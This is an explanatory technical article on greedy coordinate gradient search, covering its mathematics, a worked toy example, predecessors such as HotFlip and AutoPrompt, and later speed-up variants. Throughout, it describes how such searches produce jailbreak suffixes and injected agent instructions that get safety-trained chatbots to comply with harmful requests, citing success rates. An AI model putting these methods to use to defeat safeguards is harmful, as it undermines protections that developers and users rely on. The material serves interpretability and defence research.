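# Greedy coordinate gradient: gradient-guided search over text, and its use for interpreting language models

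## Why text is hard to optimise with gradients

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is an algorithm that searches for a short piece of text which, when placed in a language model's input, minimises or maximises some measurable quantity in the model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* as a way to produce jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. The algorithm is not specific to jailbreaks, and researchers who study the internal workings of language models also use it to search for text that strongly activates a single neuron or a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour.

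The algorithm exists because text does not suit gradient descent, the standard method of optimisation in machine learning. To train a neural network, a program computes how a tiny change in each of the network's numerical weights would affect its error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The same method can adjust the input while the weights stay fixed, which is how researchers find an image that makes a vision model respond in a chosen way. Text can't be changed by a tiny amount, because the smallest possible edit replaces one whole unit of text with another.

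### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens was common among the open models of 2023. Each token is numbered by its index in the list. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) give the example "thanks for all the", whose four tokens might have the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model has a table called the embedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector called the token's embedding. For the example phrase, the model looks up four rows, and all later computation starts from those vectors.

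Gradient-guided search depends on writing the same lookup as a multiplication by a one-hot vector. This vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a one at the position of the chosen token and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix returns that token's row. With a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0) returns row two. The result is identical to a lookup by index, but Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that the multiplication is differentiable, whereas fetching a row by its index is not. The multiplication therefore allows a program to compute a gradient with respect to the choice of token.

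The embeddings then enter a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). It is a stack of layers, each of which rewrites the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and the earlier ones. These intermediate vectors are the model's internal activations. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary; *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the operation in pseudocode. For the text "thanks for all the", an example from *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024), the output includes the probability that the next token is "fish" and a probability for each of the other 31,999 tokens.

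Suppose that a researcher wants the model to continue its input with one particular text. Zou and colleagues write the input as $x_{1:n}$ and the wanted continuation, $H$ tokens long, as $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$. The probability of the continuation is a product, with one factor for each of its tokens given everything before it:

$$p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x^{\star}_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

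The loss, or objective, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each term is the cross-entropy at one position, which for a single correct token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A target token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and one the model predicts with certainty adds nothing. Lowering the loss is therefore equivalent to raising the probability of the target text.

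Computing the loss takes one forward pass, a single run of the model on the input followed by the target text. A backward pass goes through the same computation in reverse to compute the gradient of the loss, including its gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors at the input. Running a backward pass requires access to the model's weights, called white-box access. With black-box access, one can only send text to the model and observe its output, which sometimes includes probabilities. GCG needs white-box access, so it can't be used directly on most commercial chatbots. This is seldom a problem for interpretability researchers, who mostly work on models whose weights they have.

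### Pixels and tokens

Pixel brightness is nearly continuous, so a program can compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel in an image, change each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Because each step is small, the gradient gives a good estimate of how the step will change the loss.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried both kinds of input in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, a month before GCG appeared. For images, they used three open systems that accept pictures as well as text (Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter) and searched for a picture that would make the reply begin with a chosen offensive phrase. The search started from random pixels, ran for at most 500 steps of gradient descent, and succeeded in every case.

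A failed search over text is harder to interpret, because there may have been no solution to find. Carlini and colleagues removed this doubt by building test cases with known solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, tried up to a million short token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced next. In a few cases, a sequence made the model produce a token that it would otherwise produce about once in a million times, which proved that a solution existed. They then ran two existing optimisers on these cases and accepted any sequence with the same effect. ARCA, which revises the string one token at a time, solved 11.1% of the cases. GBDA, which optimises a continuous approximation to text, solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to adjust, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

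These results do not show how much of the difficulty comes from text being discrete, since the image and text experiments used different models and targets, and an image has many thousands of adjustable numbers, while the original text tests allowed at most 20 tokens. The text result is still informative by itself, because the optimisers failed to find strings that existed. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger text optimiser might do what the image search had done, and Carlini and Nasr later co-wrote the GCG paper.

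Gradient descent can be run on the embeddings, which are continuous, but the result is hard to convert back into text. The embedding matrix contains only 32,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a vector reached by small steps will almost never coincide with the embedding of a real token, and rounding it to the nearest one moves it a long way. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) attributes the long gap between vision and language research to this kind of difficulty. Researchers had for years produced images that maximise the activation of a chosen neuron, but when they optimised embeddings in a language model and rounded them to tokens, the resulting text could activate the neuron only weakly. Work on continuous methods continues, but GCG keeps real tokens in the string throughout.

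### The size of the search

In their experiments, Zou and colleagues let the search change 20 tokens. These tokens are the optimised string, or the suffix when they follow a fixed prompt. With 32,000 choices for each token, there are 32,000²⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer that tested a billion strings per second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds to test them all, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

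Far fewer strings differ from the current one in a single token. With 20 positions and 32,000 possible tokens, there are 640,000 substitutions, including the 20 that put back the token already there. A program could test every one, choose the best, and repeat from the new string, but each test requires a forward pass, so a single step would take 640,000 passes. Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 tests at each, so a complete run used 256,000 tests, less than half the number needed for one exhaustive step.

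A search that changes one token at a time is also not guaranteed to find the best string, because the effect of each token depends on the others. A word that does nothing alone may have a large effect next to a particular word. The search can therefore get stuck at a local minimum, a string that no single substitution improves, even though changing two tokens at once would. Thompson and colleagues found that this happens frequently with GCG.

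What makes each step affordable is a method of estimating the effect of a substitution without testing it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, devised it for classifiers that process text character by character. They described the replacement of character $a$ by character $b$ as a vector with −1 in the place of $a$ and +1 in the place of $b$, which is exactly the change that the replacement makes to the one-hot vector $x$. Multiplying the gradient by this vector gives an estimate of the change in loss:

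$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

Both terms on the right are entries of the token gradient, which one forward and backward pass computes in full. For the 20-token string, this gradient has 32,000 entries at each of 20 positions, one for each of the 640,000 substitutions, so it can be used to rank them all.

The ranking is only approximate, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change that no text can produce, such as a blend of 99% of the old token and 1% of the new one. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the new token has fully replaced the old one. With a pixel, the program would make a small change and then compute a fresh gradient, but a token has to be replaced all at once, and the loss may change at a different rate or in the opposite direction between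 the two tokens. The main question in the design of GCG and related methods is how far to trust the estimate and how much real testing it needs.

### One problem, many objectives

The description so far has assumed a target text, but the search itself requires only a number to minimise. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *An Open Framework for Unifying and Advancing Discrete Text Optimization*, state the problem in a form that covers jailbreaks, audits and interpretability alike:

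$$t^{\star}=\arg\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(p_i\oplus t\oplus s_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $t$ is the optimised string, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of allowed strings, for example those of 20 tokens, and $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. Each of the $N$ inputs has a target $y_i$ and fixed text before the string ($p_i$) and after it ($s_i$), either of which may be empty. $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, and $\mathcal{L}$ is any loss that can be computed by running it. The string is optimised for a single prompt when $N=1$ and to work across many prompts when $N$ is larger. The loss can also include a term for the string itself, such as a penalty for text to which the model assigns low probability.

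Most uses of GCG in interpretation and auditing rely on one of these objectives:

- **A target text:** minimise the negative log probability of a chosen continuation.
- **An internal activation:** maximise the response of a neuron, or of some other direction in the model's activations, by minimising its negative.
- **Another prompt's output distribution:** minimise the difference between the probabilities that follow the optimised string and those that follow a reference prompt.

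Thompson and colleagues observe that attacking a model and visualising its features are nearly the same task. The main difference they note is that an attack targets the model's output, while feature visualisation targets something inside the model.

Gradient-guided search also requires the loss to be differentiable with respect to the one-hot vectors, which the general formula does not. Often the property of interest is not differentiable. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's reply contained any word from a list, a yes-or-no test without a gradient, so they optimised the probability of a particular opening to the reply instead. A string can score well on such a substitute without meeting the original aim. Zou and colleagues warn that a search which only raises the probability of "Sure" as the first word might produce a string that tells the model to forget the question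 and tell a joke. When Thompson and colleagues searched for text after which the next token would be "dog", the optimiser often filled the prompt with that word, until they excluded every prompt that contained it. In both cases the loss would be low, but the string would reveal little about the model.

### The lineage of the method

Ranking substitutions by a gradient predates today's chatbots. Ebrahimi and colleagues released HotFlip in December 2017 as a tool for attacking classifiers and for training them to resist attack. In August 2019, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to short token sequences that have the same effect on any input from a dataset, partly to analyse what models had learned. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) followed in October 2020, with a method built expressly to probe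 the knowledge in pretrained language models. Gradient-guided search became known for jailbreaks almost three years later, after the release in July 2023 of GCG, which Zou and colleagues describe as a simple extension of AutoPrompt.

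## How GCG chooses each token substitution

GCG changes one token at each step. It uses a gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for every position in the string, runs the model on a random sample of these replacements, and keeps the string with the lowest loss. "Coordinate" means a single position, and "greedy" means the search always takes the best change it has tested, regardless of which later changes that choice allows.

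### Ranking the replacements

Let $e_{\text{current}}$ be the embedding of the token now at some position, let $e_v$ be the embedding of a possible replacement $v$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current embedding. If the loss kept this slope all the way from one embedding to the other, the replacement would change it by

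$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx(e_v-e_{\text{current}})\cdot g$$

The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. Wallace and colleagues wrote the estimate in this form, and it equals HotFlip's difference between two entries of the token gradient. The one-hot vector affects the loss only through the embedding it selects, so by the chain rule the token gradient's entry for $v$ is $e_v\cdot g$. Multiplying out the brackets gives the entry for the new token minus the entry for the old one:

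$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx e_v\cdot g-e_{\text{current}}\cdot g$$

The second term is the same for every $v$, so it doesn't affect the order of the estimates at a position. GCG therefore ranks the tokens by the first term alone, as Shin and colleagues did in AutoPrompt.

The second term does matter when a program compares positions. Suppose the current token's entry is 5 at position one and −4 at position two, and the best replacement's entry is −1 at position one and −6 at position two. Position two has the lower replacement entry, but its predicted change is only −2, compared with −6 at position one. GCG doesn't need this comparison because it keeps a separate shortlist for each position and picks positions at random.

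The ranking takes little computation. Once the program has $g$ at every position, it only has to take the dot product of $g$ with each row of the embedding matrix. Shin and colleagues note that this requires as many multiplications as the model's last operation, which converts a vector into scores for the whole vocabulary. For all the models that Wallace and colleagues considered, it took less computation than a forward pass.

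### Why the estimates need testing

A case with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the ranking can go wrong. Let the loss be the squared distance between the embedding $E$ and the point (1, 1):

$$\mathcal{L}(E)=\lVert E-(1,1)\rVert^2$$

The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 2 and the gradient is (−2, −2). The vocabulary contains three other tokens, A, B and C.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss |
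|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | (3, 3) | −12 | −10 | 8 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | −3 | −1 | 0.25 |
| C | (−1, 0) | +2 | 4 | 5 |

Token A has by far the best estimate, but choosing it would raise the loss from 2 to 8. It lies in the right direction but much too far away, so the loss falls along the first third of the path to it, reaches zero at (1, 1), and then climbs. The predicted loss of −10 is impossible, since a squared distance can't be negative. Token B has a weaker estimate, but choosing it would reduce the loss to 0.25.

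For this loss, the true change is exactly the predicted change plus the squared distance between the two embeddings, so the error grows faster than the distance. The true change is −12 + 18 = 6 for A and −3 + 1.25 = −1.75 for B. Distant tokens also tend to have the most extreme estimates, because the dot product grows with distance, so the estimates at the top of the ranking tend to be the least reliable. A language model's loss is far more complicated, and the estimates can be too high or too low.

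A program that always applied the top-ranked token without testing it would first move to A. The gradient there is (4, 4), which gives predicted changes of −24 for the original token, −18 for B and −28 for C, so the program would move to C. At C the gradient is (−4, −2), and A again has the lowest estimate. The program would alternate between A and C forever, with losses of 8 and 5, both higher than the starting loss. If it instead tested the two top-ranked tokens at the start, it would measure a loss of 8 for A and 0.25 for B, and choose B. Its next shortlist would be A and B, and after testing them it would keep B.

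### One step and a full run

Zou and colleagues optimised 20 tokens over 500 steps, with a shortlist of $k=256$ tokens per position and $B=512$ candidates per step. Each step goes as follows:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current string to get the token gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Make 512 candidates. Each one is a copy of the current string in which a random token from the shortlist replaces the token at a random position.
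4. Run the model on every candidate to compute its true loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new current string.

The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 of the 640,000 possible substitutions, or 0.8%. The algorithm draws 512 candidates from the shortlists, a tenth of their total size, or about 26 for each position. The draws are independent, so a few candidates are duplicates, and a step tests about 487 different strings on average.

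Each step therefore has a less than 10% chance of testing the best substitution in the pool. The search can still make progress because it only needs a good substitution. The best 1% of the pool contains about 51 substitutions, and 512 random draws will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

Every token in a shortlist is equally likely to become a candidate, whether it is ranked first or 256th, and GCG then chooses among the candidates by the model's true loss. The gradient is therefore used to discard more than 99% of the substitutions, and $k$ controls how far the search relies on it. With $k=1$, only the top-ranked token at each position could enter the string. If $k$ equaled the size of the vocabulary, the gradient would have no effect and GCG would become a random search. Later researchers have compared GCG with random search at equal compute.

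The last step compares the candidates only with each other, not with the current string. If all of them are worse than the current string, the published algorithm still moves to the best of them, and the loss rises. This can help the search leave a local minimum, but the final string may not be the best one found, so a program should record the string with the lowest loss so far.

Almost all the computation goes into testing, since a full run makes 256,000 tests and only 500 backward passes. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) calculate that such a run on two models takes 513,000 model evaluations. This is 256,500 per model, which matches 512 tests and one gradient computation per step. By their estimate, GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than comparable methods for images, where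 one to five gradient computations can be enough.

The time this takes depends heavily on the implementation. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG with the original settings on Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, using one 48 GB GPU. Their own took about 60 minutes per run, and nanoGCG, a popular alternative, took about 149. The average final losses were close, at 0.60 and 0.63. Because the algorithm was the same, Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference in speed to engineering.

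A string with a low loss may not work once someone writes it out as text. GCG edits a sequence of tokens, whereas a user types characters, which a program called the tokenizer divides into tokens. If the search places the tokens "foot" and "ball" side by side, for instance, the text reads "football", which the tokenizer may convert into a single token. The model then receives a different sequence from the one GCG tested. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) converted every candidate into text and back, and rejected it if the tokens changed. Interpretability researchers can avoid the problem by feeding the token indices directly into the model, but others may then be unable to reproduce the result by typing the string.

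### Comparison with HotFlip and AutoPrompt

HotFlip, AutoPrompt and GCG all start from the same estimate and differ in what they do with it.

| Method | Positions considered in one step | Candidates tested | Basis of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, greedy version | All | None | Best estimate |
| AutoPrompt | One | The top $k$ at that position | True loss |
| GCG | All | $B$ random draws from the top $k$ at every position | True loss |

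Greedy HotFlip is the program from the toy case that applies the top-ranked substitution without testing it. Ebrahimi and colleagues also built a version with beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising partial solutions at each step instead of only one. It scores a sequence of changes by adding up their estimated effects on the classifier's loss, which HotFlip tries to raise. It computes a new gradient after every change, so each estimate covers only one substitution. Finding $r$ changes takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes. Computing the exact loss of every option would multiply this by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

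Untested estimates were good enough to fool the classifiers that Ebrahimi and colleagues studied. Their main target was a character-level classifier that sorted news items into four categories. In a sentence about a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%. A beam search of width 10, allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, succeeded on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. Greedy search did worse, particularly when success required high confidence.

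This was a much easier problem than making a language model write a chosen text. The classifier had only four possible answers, any of the three wrong ones would do, and a news item has many characters to change. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced whole words instead, and required each replacement to preserve the meaning, they could produce only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the texts the classifier had labelled correctly. HotFlip also came last, by a significant margin, when Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisers for making a language model produce a target response.

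The estimate is useful even when nobody intends to change the text, because the gradient used to select a token to replace also indicates which parts of the input the prediction is most sensitive to. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) presents HotFlip as an example of the link between adversarial examples and explanations that measure how much each part of the input matters.

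Methods before GCG already tested candidate substitutions with the true loss. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues shortlisted the top $k$ tokens for each position, worked through the positions from left to right, and used the true loss to decide which strings to keep in the beam. AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues, uses a simpler step that selects one position, computes the true loss for each of the top $k$ tokens there, and keeps the best. It computes the gradient on one batch of examples and tests the replacements on another, so a token is less likely to be chosen because of a peculiarity in the examples used to shortlist it.

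GCG changes AutoPrompt by spreading the tests over all the positions, and Zou and colleagues describe the effect as surprisingly large. One plausible reason is that some positions have more room for improvement than others. Suppose that one token out of 20 is a poor choice and the rest are already good. AutoPrompt can fix the poor one only when it selects that position, which happens on average once in 20 steps if it chooses at random. In the other steps, it tests only positions where a replacement gains little or does harm. GCG tests about 26 replacements at the weak position in every step. It tests fewer replacements at each position than AutoPrompt does at the one it selects, but it can choose the best of those it has sampled across all positions.

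### One string for several prompts and models

GCG can also optimise a single string to work in many contexts. For example, to find a suffix that makes a model answer any question in French, a researcher could collect 25 questions, write the opening of a French answer to each, and optimise one suffix to minimise the sum of the 25 losses. At each step, the program adds up the token gradients from all the prompts to make the shortlists, then adds up the losses to choose between candidates.

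Zou and colleagues also clip each gradient to unit norm (a length of one) before adding it to the others. Otherwise, a prompt with a gradient ten times as large as the others would largely determine the shortlists. They don't clip the losses, so a candidate can win by greatly improving the loss on one prompt while slightly worsening it on another.

The second change is to add the prompts gradually. The search begins with one prompt and adds the next only after finding a suffix that works on all the prompts so far. Zou and colleagues report better results from this than from optimising for every prompt from the start. The early steps also take less compute, because testing a candidate suffix requires a forward pass on each model for every prompt in use. With 25 prompts and two models, a step with 512 candidates takes 25,600 passes. Hofer and colleagues, using somewhat different settings, found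 that a run took about 1.5 hours for a single task and 21.9 hours for a set of 18.

The same sum can include several models if they share a tokenizer. The token gradient has one entry per vocabulary item, so entry 4,000 refers to the same token in each model, and GCG can add the models' gradients directly. Gradients with respect to embeddings can't be added this way, because each model has its own embedding matrix and the vectors may differ in length.

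Strings that work across inputs are useful for analysis because their effect can't depend on the details of one text. Wallace and colleagues looked for such a string using models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. They used the averaged gradients of two models to search for a single word to put before the second sentence. Adding "nobody" reduced both models' accuracy from about 89% to less than 0.2% on the pairs where the second sentence did follow. It also reduced the accuracy of a third model, whose gradients they had not used, from 90.9% to 0.5%. The failure was far too general to come from unusual sentences, and they traced it to known biases in the three models' shared training dataset.

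### The experiments of 2023

The original paper's clearest test of GCG as an optimiser was whether it could make a chatbot output an exact text. Zou and colleagues compiled 500 harmful strings of the kind that chatbots learn to avoid, averaging 16 tokens, and used the first 100. The optimised string was the entire user message, and a trial succeeded only if the model reproduced the target in full. They ran the test on two open chatbots with about 7 billion parameters each, Vicuna-7B (trained on ChatGPT's responses) and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with two methods, PEZ and GBDA, that optimise continuous quantities and convert them into tokens.

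| Method | Vicuna-7B: exact matches | Vicuna-7B: loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat: exact matches | Llama-2-7B-Chat: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |

If these losses are averaged over tokens, as is usual, GCG's loss of 0.1 on Vicuna corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.90 for each target token, AutoPrompt's 0.5 to about 0.61, and PEZ's 2.3 to about 0.10. The differences in exact matches are larger because a single wrong token prevents a match, and the average target has 16 tokens.

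The four methods used different amounts of computation. All of them ran for 500 steps, but PEZ and GBDA optimised 16 strings in parallel, which took about 8,000 gradient computations for each target, while GCG made 256,000 tests. The complete failure of PEZ and GBDA is therefore weak evidence about how they would do with the same budget as GCG.

AutoPrompt is a fairer comparison because it had the same number of tests per step as GCG, but the settings may still have favoured GCG. With $k=256$, a single position offers at most 256 different candidates, so if Zou and colleagues applied the shared settings literally, at least half of AutoPrompt's 512 tests in each step were repeats. GCG drew from 5,120 candidates and would have repeated only about 5% of its tests. Part of its advantage may therefore come from testing more distinct strings, as well as from being able to change any position.

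The gap between AutoPrompt and GCG also depends on how demanding the target is, because a weaker optimiser can do as well as a stronger one when many different strings would work but falls behind when few would. In a second task, Zou and colleagues counted any genuine attempt to comply with a harmful request as a success. With a separate suffix for each request, AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of the requests to Vicuna and GCG on 99%, a much smaller gap than in the exact-text task. On Llama-2 the figures were 45% and 56%. When they optimised one suffix for 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones, both methods reached 98% on Vicuna, but on Llama-2 AutoPrompt reached 35% and GCG 84%.

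Some suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones. When they could try several suffixes per request, success rates reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. Hofer and colleagues, by contrast, studied instructions hidden in the data that an AI agent reads. They found that strings optimised on the small open model Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

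## Variants that change one part of GCG

Since 2023, researchers have published many versions of GCG that keep its basic loop and change one part. Most aim to make the search faster. The time a run takes is approximately the number of steps, times the number of candidates per step, times the time needed to test one candidate, so a variant can shorten the run by reducing any of the three.

Nearly all of this computation goes into testing candidates, not into the gradient. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) reduced GCG from 512 candidates to 20 on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, and the time to optimise one string fell from 85 minutes to 3. They point out that a perfectly accurate gradient would make testing unnecessary, because the program could apply the top-ranked substitution.

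The gradient gives almost no guidance on which of GCG's shortlisted tokens are best, so GCG has to test many candidates to find a good one. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the predicted and true rankings of the shortlisted tokens over 640 samples. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for none, was 0.044. This measurement doesn't cover the rest of the vocabulary, and the gradient may still separate the shortlist from it.

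### Correcting the gradient

Momentum is a standard technique in the training of neural networks, where each update follows a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one alone. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, applied it to GCG and called the result MAC. If $g_t$ is the token gradient at step $t$, MAC makes its shortlists from

$$g\leftarrow\mu g+(1-\mu)g_t$$

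With $\mu=0$ this is ordinary GCG. With $\mu=0.6$, the latest gradient has a weight of 40%, the one before it 24%, and so on. The older gradients are still relevant because each step changes only one token, so they were computed on a very similar string.

Zhang and Wei tested MAC on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B in short runs of 20 steps, and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When they optimised a separate string for each request, the best setting raised the success rate on Vicuna from 75.0% to 76.6%, while the strongest momentum they tried lowered it to 72.4%. When they optimised one string for 20 requests, the success rate rose more, from 38.1% to 48.6%. Their algorithm computes the gradient for one request at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues sum the gradients of all the requests in use. Momentum may therefore have helped here mainly by restoring some of that sum.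 The results varied widely between the five runs, with standard deviations of 8.7 points for GCG and 15.0 for MAC.

*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) later compared MAC with GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found almost no benefit from MAC. With up to 1,000 steps per string, MAC succeeded on 28 of 50 requests and GCG on 27, and the two methods took nearly the same time.

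Li, Guo and colleagues instead changed how the program computes the gradient inside the model. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention module and a second small network, and each of these adds its output to the vector it receives. If $z_m$ is the vector entering module $R_m$, then

$$z_{m+1}=z_m+R_m(z_m)$$

The gradient therefore flows back along two routes, one through the module and one through the "skip connection" that carries $z_m$ forward unchanged. Li, Guo and colleagues found that in most blocks the gradients from the two routes pointed in partly opposite directions and so weakened each other. They also ran the model on a string with one token altered, copied the vectors from one route into a run on the original string, and measured how much the loss changed. Copying vectors from the skip connections changed the loss much more than copying them from the modules.

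This suggested that the gradient through the skip connections predicts the effect of a substitution better than the gradient through the modules does. The first correction, LSGM, halves every module's contribution to the gradient. With 20 candidates per step, 72% of the strings it found made Llama-2-7B-Chat write the exact target text, up from 54% without it. Reducing the skip connections' contribution instead lowered the figure to zero.

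Their second correction, LILA, replaces the gradient at one token's position in a middle layer with the difference between two vectors, found by subtracting the vector that the current string produces there from the one that the starting string produced. The loss has usually fallen since the start, so moving back towards the starting vector should raise it, just as moving along the gradient would. Replacing the gradient at every position made GCG worse, with 44% exact matches, but replacing it at a single position gave 70%.

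Together, the two corrections reached 87% in about 3 minutes per string, compared with 60% in 85 minutes for GCG with its usual 512 candidates. On Mistral-7B, however, the corrections improved only speed, with the corrected version reaching 94% with 20 candidates and the original reaching 95% with 512. The altered gradient is no longer the true slope of the loss, but this does not harm the final choice, because GCG still compares the candidates by their true loss.

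### Choosing positions

GCG randomly picks which token positions to change. Li, Hao and colleagues noticed that the substitutions GCG selected in a run of 1,000 steps usually replaced a token whose entry in the token gradient was positive. Their variant, MAGIC, changes only positions where this entry is positive.

The reason is the old token's entry, which GCG drops from its estimate. The full estimate subtracts this entry, so a high value makes any replacement look better. In the earlier example, where the current tokens had entries of 5 and −4, MAGIC would keep the first position and exclude the second, which is the right choice by these estimates.

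However, the sign alone can be misleading. If the current token's entry is −1 and the best replacement's is −10, the predicted change is −9. MAGIC would exclude this position but keep one with entries of 1 and −2, where the predicted change is only −3. Comparing the full differences would avoid this, and the program has already computed all the entries needed.

MAGIC also changes several tokens at once. If $J$ positions have positive entries, each candidate replaces the tokens at about $\sqrt{J}$ of them, so with nine such positions it would replace three tokens. On the same 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the combined changes raised the success rate from 54% to 74% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 334. Each step still took 8.9 seconds, so the speed-up of about 1.5 times came entirely from needing fewer steps.

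*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces I-GCG, which includes a more cautious way to change several tokens at once. It first tests single substitutions as usual and takes the seven with the lowest loss. It then builds and tests seven candidates that combine them, the first containing only the best substitution, the second the best two, and so on.

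Testing the combinations is necessary because two good substitutions can interfere with each other. Since the first of the new candidates is the one GCG would have chosen, the extra stage can never produce a worse result for that step. It raises the time per step only from 5.41 to 5.50 seconds. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it increased the success rate from 54% to 72% and reduced the average number of steps from 510 to 418. But it can only combine substitutions that individually rank among the best seven, so it will miss a pair of tokens that work well together but badly on their own.

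Some positions may not need a token. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gives each position a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the token's embedding. The loss includes a penalty on the average mask, so a mask falls towards zero unless its token is useful. The program removes tokens with low masks and restores them if their removal raises the loss.

Mask-GCG found very few tokens it could remove. Averaged over Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-7B, it shortened 30-token strings by 7.5% (just over two tokens) and 20-token strings by 4.1% (less than one token). Punctuation and function words tended to have the lowest mask values. The small reductions suggest that most of the apparent gibberish in an optimised string contributes to its effect, which is useful to know when interpreting one.

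Mask-GCG ran about 17% faster on average with no significant change in success. Most of the saving came from Llama-2-7B, where the time for 30-token strings fell from 1,286 to 819 seconds. The time on Vicuna barely changed. Removing three of 30 tokens would not by itself cut the time per test by a third, so the Llama-2-7B runs probably also needed fewer steps.

### Testing fewer candidates

Faster-GCG tries to improve the choice of candidates before any testing. Li, Li and colleagues start from the fact that the gradient is least reliable for distant tokens, and add a penalty proportional to the distance between the old and new embeddings:

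$$\text{score}(v)=e_v\cdot g+\lambda\lVert e_v-e_{\text{current}}\rVert$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a penalty with $\lambda=4$ gives the distant token A a score of 4.97 and the nearer token B a score of 1.47, so B, the better choice, now ranks first. The scores no longer estimate the change in loss, but only their order matters. In the real model, a penalty with $\lambda=10$ raised the agreement between predicted and true rankings from 0.044 to 0.285.

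Faster-GCG applies the penalty only after it has used the ordinary gradient to pick the shortlist, so it can't recover a good token that the gradient left out. The improved ranking matters because the program favors higher-ranked tokens when it draws candidates. It draws the token ranked $r$ out of $K$ with a probability proportional to $(K+1-r)^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature setting. When $\tau=1$ and $K=256$, the top token is 256 times as likely to be drawn as the last one. A high temperature makes the draw nearly even, as in GCG, and a temperature close to zero always selects the top tokens. The program also records every string it tests to avoid repeats, which made up about 6% of GCG's tests.

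With these changes, Li, Li and colleagues cut the budget from 256,000 tests to 32,000 and the running time by a factor of seven. A revised version of their work covers five open models released between July 2023 and February 2026. With the smaller budget, the success rate averaged 78.1% across the models and was 88.7% on the newest model, Qwen3.5-4B.

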